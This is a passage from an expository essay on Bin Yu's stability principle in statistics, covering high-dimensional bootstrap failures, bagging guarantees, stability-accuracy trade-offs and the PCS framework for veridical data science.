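Yu calls this a perturbation argument and compares it to the swapping proof of the central limit theorem. The comparison is fair, but the proof shows that $r$ is stable, and a researcher never observes $r$. As data accumulate at a fixed $\kappa$, each coefficient becomes more precise, but there are more of them, so the total error $r$ stays the same. A stable $r$ also doesn't establish that the ten largest coefficients would still be the ten largest if a tenth of the observations were removed.

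The comparison between OLS and LAD is closer to a check on a scientific conclusion. Since $r^2/p$ is the variance of a coefficient across fresh data sets, the estimate changes less when someone repeats the study if $r$ is smaller. Yu counts repeating the study as a perturbation, and in that sense OLS is more stable than LAD above $\kappa \approx 0.3$.

### How far the result reaches the brain data

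The theorem doesn't cover the brain models because they have more predictors than observations, so OLS without a penalty has no unique solution. The ratio $p/n$ is 1.19 with the reduced feature set and 3.6 with all 26,220 features. Yu reports simulations that combined predictors from an fMRI experiment with double-exponential errors, and OLS again did better when $p/n$ was above about 0.3. She takes this as "some insurance" for using squared errors. The simulations do show that the crossover doesn't depend on exactly normal predictors.

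The penalty is a bigger difference between the theory and the brain study. Yu mentions preliminary results suggesting that similar phenomena occur with penalised fits "in non-sparse cases", but the Lasso is most useful when few predictors matter. Bickel cites work by Bradic, Fan and Wang (2011) on sparse models with robust losses, where the classical variance formula applies again, with the number of relevant predictors in place of $p$. ESCV kept about 24 features per voxel, or 0.3% of the number of observations. If those were the relevant features and the errors were double-exponential, LAD could be the better choice after all. Yu doesn't report the shape of the errors in the brain data, so the question she started with remains open.

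### Bootstrap intervals that fail in opposite directions

The same theory raises a problem for the bootstrap. In *Can We Trust the Bootstrap in High-dimensions?*, El Karoui and Purdom (2018) require only that it give a good confidence interval for one coefficient chosen in advance, which they call a minimalist requirement.

They tested two versions. The residual bootstrap keeps the predictors fixed and creates new responses by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values. The pairs bootstrap draws whole observations, each response together with its predictors. They also tested intervals based on the jackknife's estimate of variance. The simulations had $n = 500$, normal predictors and normal errors, with 1,000 runs per setting. A correct 95% interval misses the true coefficient 5% of the time. The 2016 preprint, *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, gives these rates:

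| $p/n$ | OLS, residual | OLS, pairs | OLS, jackknife | LAD, residual | LAD, pairs | LAD, jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 8.9% |
| 0.1 | 6.0% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 11.3% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 9.8% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 13.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The residual bootstrap produces intervals that are too narrow because OLS fits part of the noise, leaving residuals with a variance of about $\sigma^2(1 - p/n)$. At $p/n = 0.5$, the residuals have about half the variance of the errors, which makes the intervals about 29% too narrow. This alone implies an error rate of roughly 17%.

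The pairs bootstrap has the opposite problem and overestimates variance. A resampled data set contains only about 63% of the original observations, some of them several times, but the number of coefficients to estimate stays the same. At $p/n = 0.5$, the pairs bootstrap typically overestimated the variance of an OLS coefficient by a factor of 2.8, and its intervals were 74% too wide. When some observations had much larger predictor values than others, the intervals were up to 3.6 times too wide. Above $p/n \approx 0.63$, the resampled data usually can't determine the OLS coefficients.

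The jackknife deletes one observation at a time, as the proof does, but it overestimates the variance of an OLS coefficient by a factor of $1/(1-\kappa)$ when the predictors are normal. For LAD at $p/n = 0.5$, the typical factor was 14.

### What this means for Yu's choice of perturbation

The observations in these simulations were independent draws from one distribution, the case where Yu expected statisticians to agree on the bootstrap. Independence is therefore not enough to make the bootstrap appropriate for every aim. Her definition allows for this, but when she discusses which perturbations are suitable, she considers dependence between observations and not the ratio $p/n$.

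The pairs bootstrap is too strict as a stability check, so a result is still useful if the effect remains clear under it. Failing the check is weak evidence against an effect, because real effects fail it too. The residual bootstrap is too lenient, so an effect that passes may not be real.

Subsampling needs similar care. A random half of the data has twice the ratio $p/n$, so at $\kappa = 0.5$ it has as many predictors as observations, and OLS breaks down. Leaving out a tenth, as in ten-fold cross-validation, raises $\kappa$ from 0.5 to 0.56 and the expected squared prediction error from 4 to 4.5 when $\sigma^2 = 2$. An analyst comparing models on the same splits can tolerate that distortion. ESCV likewise needs only a ranking of penalties, which would be unchanged if the variance estimate were too large by the same factor at every penalty, but nobody has shown that the factor is constant.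 Selection frequencies can still show that a model is unstable, but an analyst shouldn't read them as probabilities that a predictor matters.

*A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) shows that the bootstrap also adds bias to ridge regression, a penalized method, even with one predictor. Ridge multiplies the true coefficient, on average, by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the predictor's mean square. Suppose $s = \lambda = 1$, so the factor is 0.5, and resampling makes $s$ either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average factor drops to 0.47, so the bootstrap shrinks the coefficient more than the original fit did. The Lasso has a similar problem. Beyond linear models, *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) found both the standard parametric bootstrap and the pairs bootstrap incorrect for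 high-dimensional logistic regression.

### Proposed corrections

For OLS, dividing each residual by the square root of its expected share of the error variance corrects the residual bootstrap. For other losses, El Karoui and Purdom draw from leave-one-out prediction errors, rescaled to match the estimated error variance. With double-exponential errors, this lowered LAD's error rate at $p/n = 0.5$ from 18.2% to 3.0%. They correct the pairs bootstrap by making the random weights on observations less variable, but this correction is more delicate. At $p/n = 0.5$ the right tuning constant is 0.92, and using 0.95 makes the variance about 30% too large. The right value also depends on the distribution of the predictors. In the preprint, they concluded that a universal, robust bootstrap may be difficult to achieve in high dimensions, while in the abstract of the published version they describe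 the new methods as "dimensionality adaptive and robust".

Liang and Ma (2026), in *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, replace resampling with simulation. They train a diffusion model, a type of generative model, on the observed responses and predictors together, then generate new observations and refit OLS to them. This avoids the repeated observations of the pairs bootstrap. In simulations with $n = 500$, the estimated variance was close to the correct value when the predictors were independent. It was less accurate when some observations had much larger predictor values than others, but still much better than the pairs bootstrap at moderate to large $p/n$. Training the diffusion model only on residuals didn't work because the fit had already removed part of the noise.

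Their theorem covers OLS with $p < n$, normal errors and a restricted class of predictor distributions, and it assumes that the diffusion model has learned the data's distribution accurately enough. To check a regression, an analyst would therefore have to trust a model of all its predictors. The theorem does not cover penalised fits with more predictors than observations, as in the brain study.

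## How the paper was received and how it led to PCS

Statisticians have cited the 2013 paper for several purposes, often in a single sentence about stability as a general principle. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) cites it on reproducibility in science, and *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (Chakraborty, Luo and Barber, 2026) cites it on choosing between models. *Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) credits Yu with arguing that decisions should hold up under different reasonable models. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber and Samworth, 2026) cites the paper to support the view that stability is desirable in its own right. A limited search found no published criticism of the paper itself.

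These brief citations show that the principle has become familiar, but not that anyone has tested it. The more useful response has been mathematical work on how to measure and produce stability, and on what trade-offs it requires.

### A general measure of stability

Yu defined stability relative to an aim and a perturbation, but gave no general formula. Barber and Samworth provide one. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be an analysis that turns data into a number, $Z$ the original data and $Z'$ a perturbed version. The distribution $P$ describes how the pair $(Z, Z')$ arises. The measure is the expected squared change in the output:

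$$\beta_P^2(\mathcal{A}) = E_P\bigl|\mathcal{A}(Z') - \mathcal{A}(Z)\bigr|^2.$$

The aim determines $\mathcal{A}$ and the perturbation determines $P$, so the measure can't be calculated until the analyst has specified both. In the earlier example of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 26, if $P$ deletes one number at random, $\beta_P^2$ is 5.125 for the mean and 0.2 for the median. If $P$ instead corrects the 4 to 4.9, the values are 0.03 and 0.81, so the mean is more stable.

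The measure can also describe feature selection. Let the output be 1 if the Lasso selects a particular feature and 0 if it doesn't. Then $\beta_P^2$ is the probability that the perturbation changes the selection. ESCV doesn't measure this probability because it compares fitted values.

### What bagging guarantees

Leo Breiman proposed bagging (bootstrap aggregating) in 1996 as a way to stabilise any algorithm by fitting it to many resampled data sets and averaging the predictions. Yu mentioned this kind of averaging in 2013 but considered it unsuitable for interpretation, because an average of sparse models is not sparse.

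Soloff and colleagues proved that bagging stabilises every algorithm whose output lies in a bounded range, say from 0 to 1. The simplest case shows why. Suppose each observation enters a resampled data set independently with probability $p$ (in this argument $p$ is not the number of predictors). Let $f$ be the prediction that one resampled data set gives for a fixed new case. The bagged prediction $\bar f$ averages $f$ over all resampled data sets, and $\bar f_{-i}$ averages it over those that leave out observation $i$. Then

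$$\bar f - \bar f_{-i} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, I_i)}{1-p},$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if the resampled data set includes observation $i$ and 0 otherwise. One observation can have a large effect if $f$ depends mainly on whether that observation is present. But a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and the $n$ observations have to share it. Since the $I_i$ are independent with variance $p(1-p)$, the squared covariances add up to at most $p(1-p)/4$. Dividing by $(1-p)^2$ and averaging over the observations gives

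$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar f - \bar f_{-i}\right)^2 \le \frac{1}{4n}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The left side is $\beta_P^2$ for deleting one observation at random. For random half-samples of fixed size, $n$ becomes $n-1$ on the right. With 500 observations, the typical (root-mean-square) change in a prediction is then at most 0.022. The result needs no assumption about the distribution of the data or the number of predictors, but it does assume an average over all possible resamples. Matching the result with a finite number would take about as many resamples as observations, which Soloff and colleagues call typically unrealistic.

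The guarantee covers the deletion of a random observation, not the worst-case deletion. For example, an algorithm might output 1 if the new case appears in the training data and 0 if it doesn't. Bagging this algorithm over half-samples gives an output of 0.5 for a case that appears once, and deleting that observation lowers the output to 0.

Broderick and colleagues describe a similar case in real research, an analysis of seven randomised trials of microcredit (small loans in developing countries). Rerunning the analysis with each possible small subset left out in turn would take far too much computing, so they used an approximation to find the most influential subset. Dropping less than 1% of the data changed the conclusion about average effects. Ordinary subsampling could easily have missed this problem, because a random 1% would rarely contain just those households.

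### Why refitting cannot certify an algorithm

Bagging replaces the original algorithm with an averaged one. A scientist who wants to keep the original might instead test whether it is already stable. Luo and Barber (2024) show in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* that such a test can achieve little.

They call an algorithm stable if leaving out one training observation changes its prediction for a new case by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. The probability is over fresh data from an unknown distribution. The tester can run the algorithm on any data, real or invented, but can't read its code. A valid test may certify an unstable algorithm with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the algorithm and the distribution. If the response can take infinitely many values, the probability of certifying even a perfectly stable algorithm is at most

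$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{1-\delta}\right)^{N/n},$$

where $N$ is the number of observations available, each with its response, and $n$ is the size of the training set. Take $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$. An analyst who uses all the data for one fit has $N = n$, and the limit is 5.6%, hardly better than certifying 5% of algorithms at random. The limit reaches 100% only when $N$ is about 28 times $n$. The analyst could split the data into 29 parts and test the algorithm on samples of that size, but this wouldn't certify the fit to the full data.

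Yu's kind of check is still possible because it measures something narrower. Refitting without each observation in turn shows exactly how much a result depends on single observations in the given data set. A researcher can report that a conclusion held in 98 of 100 subsamples, but can't infer from this that the method would be equally stable on new data. That inference requires either a proof based on how the algorithm works, which exists for ridge regression and nearest-neighbour methods, or a modification such as bagging.

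### What stability costs in accuracy

Yu accepted that requiring stability makes conclusions more conservative, without calculating the price. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated it for several estimation problems.

The simplest example is estimating the mean of a distribution from $n$ observations between $-r$ and $r$. Replacing one observation can move the sample mean by up to $2r/n$. Suppose an analyst requires an estimate that moves by at most half that, $r/n$. Changing all $n$ observations from $-r$ to $r$, one at a time, then moves the estimate by at most $r$, although the true mean has moved by $2r$. The estimate must therefore be wrong by at least $r/2$ either when every observation is $-r$ or when every observation is $r$, however large $n$ is. With $n = 100$ and $r = 1$, the smallest achievable worst-case mean squared error is about 0.008. Requiring the estimate to be as stable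 as the sample mean does not increase this error, but requiring it to be twice as stable raises the error to 0.25.

With heavy-tailed data, the accuracy lost by requiring stability depends on whether the requirement limits the largest or the average effect of deleting one observation. A single observation can be arbitrarily large, so limiting the largest effect means discarding extreme values, and accuracy falls gradually as the limit tightens. Limiting only the average effect, to a level of order $1/n$, barely reduces accuracy.

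An analyst therefore shouldn't try to maximize stability. It makes more sense to decide first whether to guard against random or worst-case deletions, and to report accuracy alongside stability.

### From three principles to PCS

By 2017 Yu was presenting stability as one of a set of principles. In *Three Principles of Data Science*, a talk at the data-mining conference KDD, Yu (2017) listed them as predictability, stability and computability. Equitable Growth, in a blog post titled *Must-See*, reproduced the abstract of a talk with the same title as Yu's that September, and asked why there were three principles and not five. According to the abstract, good prediction "implicitly assumes stability between past and future", and neither prediction nor stability is any use without feasible computation.

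Yu and Kumbier presented the full framework, PCS, in *Veridical Data Science* (2019), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2020. "Veridical" means truthful. The definition of stability is nearly unchanged from the 2013 paper, which had called suitable perturbations both "reasonable" and "appropriate". Yu and Kumbier treat the two words as synonyms, meaning that a perturbation is well justified by knowledge of the field and of how the data arose.

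The biggest change is that under PCS the analyst perturbs every judgment call from the question onwards, whereas the 2013 paper dealt mainly with modelling. For example, a biologist who wants to know what regulates a gene could measure which molecules bind to the DNA near it, or how the gene's activity varies with theirs over time. She must then choose how to normalise measurements from different laboratories, and whether to fit a random forest or a logistic regression. Under PCS, she should draw only conclusions that hold across all the defensible choices.

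As a reality check before examining stability, the analyst tests each model's predictions, preferably on data left out of the fitting, and discards models that predict too poorly. Suppose an analyst has two cleaned data sets, three models and 100 bootstrap samples of each data set. If one model fails the check, 400 estimates remain. The analyst can report the range from their 10th to 90th percentile, which Yu and Kumbier call a perturbation interval. Its reliability depends on whether the perturbations cover the choices that matter, so it is not a confidence interval in the usual sense. The bootstrap's errors also carry over to the interval when there are many predictors.

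Computability concerns whether the analyst can carry out all this work. With 1,000 candidate genes there are about 166 million possible three-way interactions, so the biologist may have to restrict the search. PCS requires her to document that restriction and her reasons for it, as with every judgment call, in a notebook that combines code, results and explanation.

One can read ESCV as an early version of all three PCS principles, although Yu did not use the three-part scheme in 2013. Cross-validation supplied the predictions, ES measured stability, and reusing the same fits limited the computation. PCS also requires the selected model to meet a minimum predictive accuracy, which ESCV does not.

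Others had proposed multiverse analysis, a similar approach to data cleaning in which a researcher repeats an analysis on data sets processed in different ways. Yu and Kumbier say they developed the stability principle independently, but that it leads naturally to a multiverse-style analysis. PCS adds a check of how well each model predicts, so a model that predicts poorly doesn't count as much as the rest.

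### Nineteen versions of one data set

The best direct evidence for extending stability to data cleaning comes from a class project at Berkeley, which Rewolinski and Yu describe in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025). Graduate students cleaned data from 25 emergency departments on more than 43,000 children with head injuries. The medical aim was to spare children unnecessary CT scans, which carry a small risk of cancer, without missing serious brain injuries.

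All the students had the same instructions, documentation and advice from a paediatric emergency doctor. They still had to decide how to handle missing and contradictory entries, such as a coma score that didn't equal the sum of its three parts. Nineteen of the 57 students allowed their data sets to be used. Some had dropped nearly a third of the patients, and some had kept less than a fifth of the variables.

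Rewolinski and Yu first applied one existing decision rule to all 19 data sets. The rule recommends a scan for children with an altered mental state or signs of a skull fracture, and every student had kept the variables it needs. The false negative rate, which reflects serious injuries the rule misses, ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. They then drew 100 bootstrap samples from each data set and applied the rule to each sample. The rates varied more across the 19 data sets than across the bootstrap samples of any single data set, partly because of a few outliers.

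For a second test, they fitted a logistic regression to 70% of each data set and evaluated it on the rest. Their rule was to recommend a scan when the predicted probability of serious injury exceeded 1 in 313, the estimated risk that a head scan will cause cancer in a child. The interquartile range of the false negative rate across students was wider than the bootstrap range for 14 of the 19 data sets.

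In this project, cleaning decisions moved the results about as much as sampling variation did. The first test is more convincing because the rule was fixed. In the second, each model also had its own set of test patients, so some of the spread probably comes from the split rather than from cleaning. Even in the first test, a student who dropped patients changed the group on which the rule was judged. The 19 students were also volunteers in a course, and some of their choices may have been mistakes that an experienced analyst would reject, which would not count as reasonable perturbations.

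Bootstrap variation shrinks as the number of patients grows, but disagreement about how to treat a missing value doesn't. Cleaning should therefore matter relatively more in a large data set like this one than in a study of 50 patients.

Rewolinski and Yu extend the same idea to generative AI. They advise analysts to ask several chatbots the same question, reword it to see whether the answer changes, and check the output against reliable outside sources. The abstract for Yu's lecture on November 6, 2026, in Florida State University's *Myles Hollander Distinguished Lectureship 2026*, attributes many of the risks of AI to hidden uncertainty from human judgment calls.

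### Who decides what is reasonable

The main objection to the principle is that it lets the analyst decide which perturbations are reasonable. Someone who wants a result to survive can choose mild ones, and an honest analyst can overlook one that would change the result. Broderick and colleagues note that it is hard to define a range of reasonable models mathematically. It is easiest to vary one setting of a single model, but that leaves most of the other choices untested.

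Analyses can also agree because they share an error. One member of that group helped build a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election for *The Economist*. During the campaign, the forecasters refitted their model under alternative scenarios, such as leaving out one state's polls at a time, and their checks eventually uncovered bugs. But the polls were off by about 2.5 percentage points across the country, and Joe Biden did worse than forecast in almost every state. Leaving out one state's polls can't reveal an error that the other states' polls share. The national result still fell within the forecast's 90% intervals, partly because the forecasters knew how polls can fail and had included a term for polling errors common to many states.

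Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice of perturbations is subjective. They reply that traditional inference also depends on a judgment, the choice of a probability model, which analysts often make little effort to justify. PCS requires analysts to justify each perturbation in writing, so that readers can dispute it, and to test models against reality.

The comparison with traditional inference is fair. Documentation is a good answer to perturbations that are too mild if someone reads it and can rerun the work, but rerunning it is often impossible. For example, the team that collected the head-injury data published them with the forms but, according to Rewolinski and Yu, released no code for cleaning or modelling. Documentation helps less with a shared error, because analysts can record only the choices they know they are making.

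A reality check can expose a shared error only if the new data don't contain it. Polls held back from the fitting would have had the same bias as the rest, and only the election revealed it. Held-out data also may not show which gene or visual feature drives a response, since a wrong feature can predict as well as the right one. Yu and Kumbier present PCS in such cases as a way to recommend hypotheses for further study. Rewolinski and Yu cite a search for genetic drivers of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a heart disease, in which the researchers confirmed the candidates from their statistical analysis with laboratory experiments.
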